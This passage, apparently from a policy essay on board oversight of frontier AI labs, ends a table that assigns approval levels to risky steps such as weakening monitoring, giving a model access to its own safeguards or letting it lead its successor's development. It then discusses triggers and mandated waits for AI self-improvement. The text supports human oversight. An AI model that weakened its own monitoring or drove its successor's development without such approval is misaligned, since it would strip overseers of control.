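| Weaken monitoring, or give a model access to its own safeguards | Executives, with the safety team's written agreement |
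| Start a training run that could cross a capability threshold | Executives, after the board committee has seen the forecast and the safety plan |
| Let a model lead the development of its successor | The full board |

Timing oversight is harder for these boards. OpenAI's April 2025 framework classifies self-improvement as critical if a model is a superhuman research scientist. It also does so if AI produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (four weeks, for example) and sustains that pace for several months. If "several" means three, the company would have produced about three new generations before it met the second condition, and all three could arrive between quarterly board meetings.

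Directors therefore need an earlier trigger, such as the first time progress reaches twice its 2024 speed. The company would then not use its newest model for research until the committee had met, read the assessors' findings and voted to continue. Amodei has proposed a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, which would leave time for such a meeting. A board could adopt the same wait without a law, but it would then have to decide, as Anthropic did in February, whether to keep a limit that its competitors do not share.
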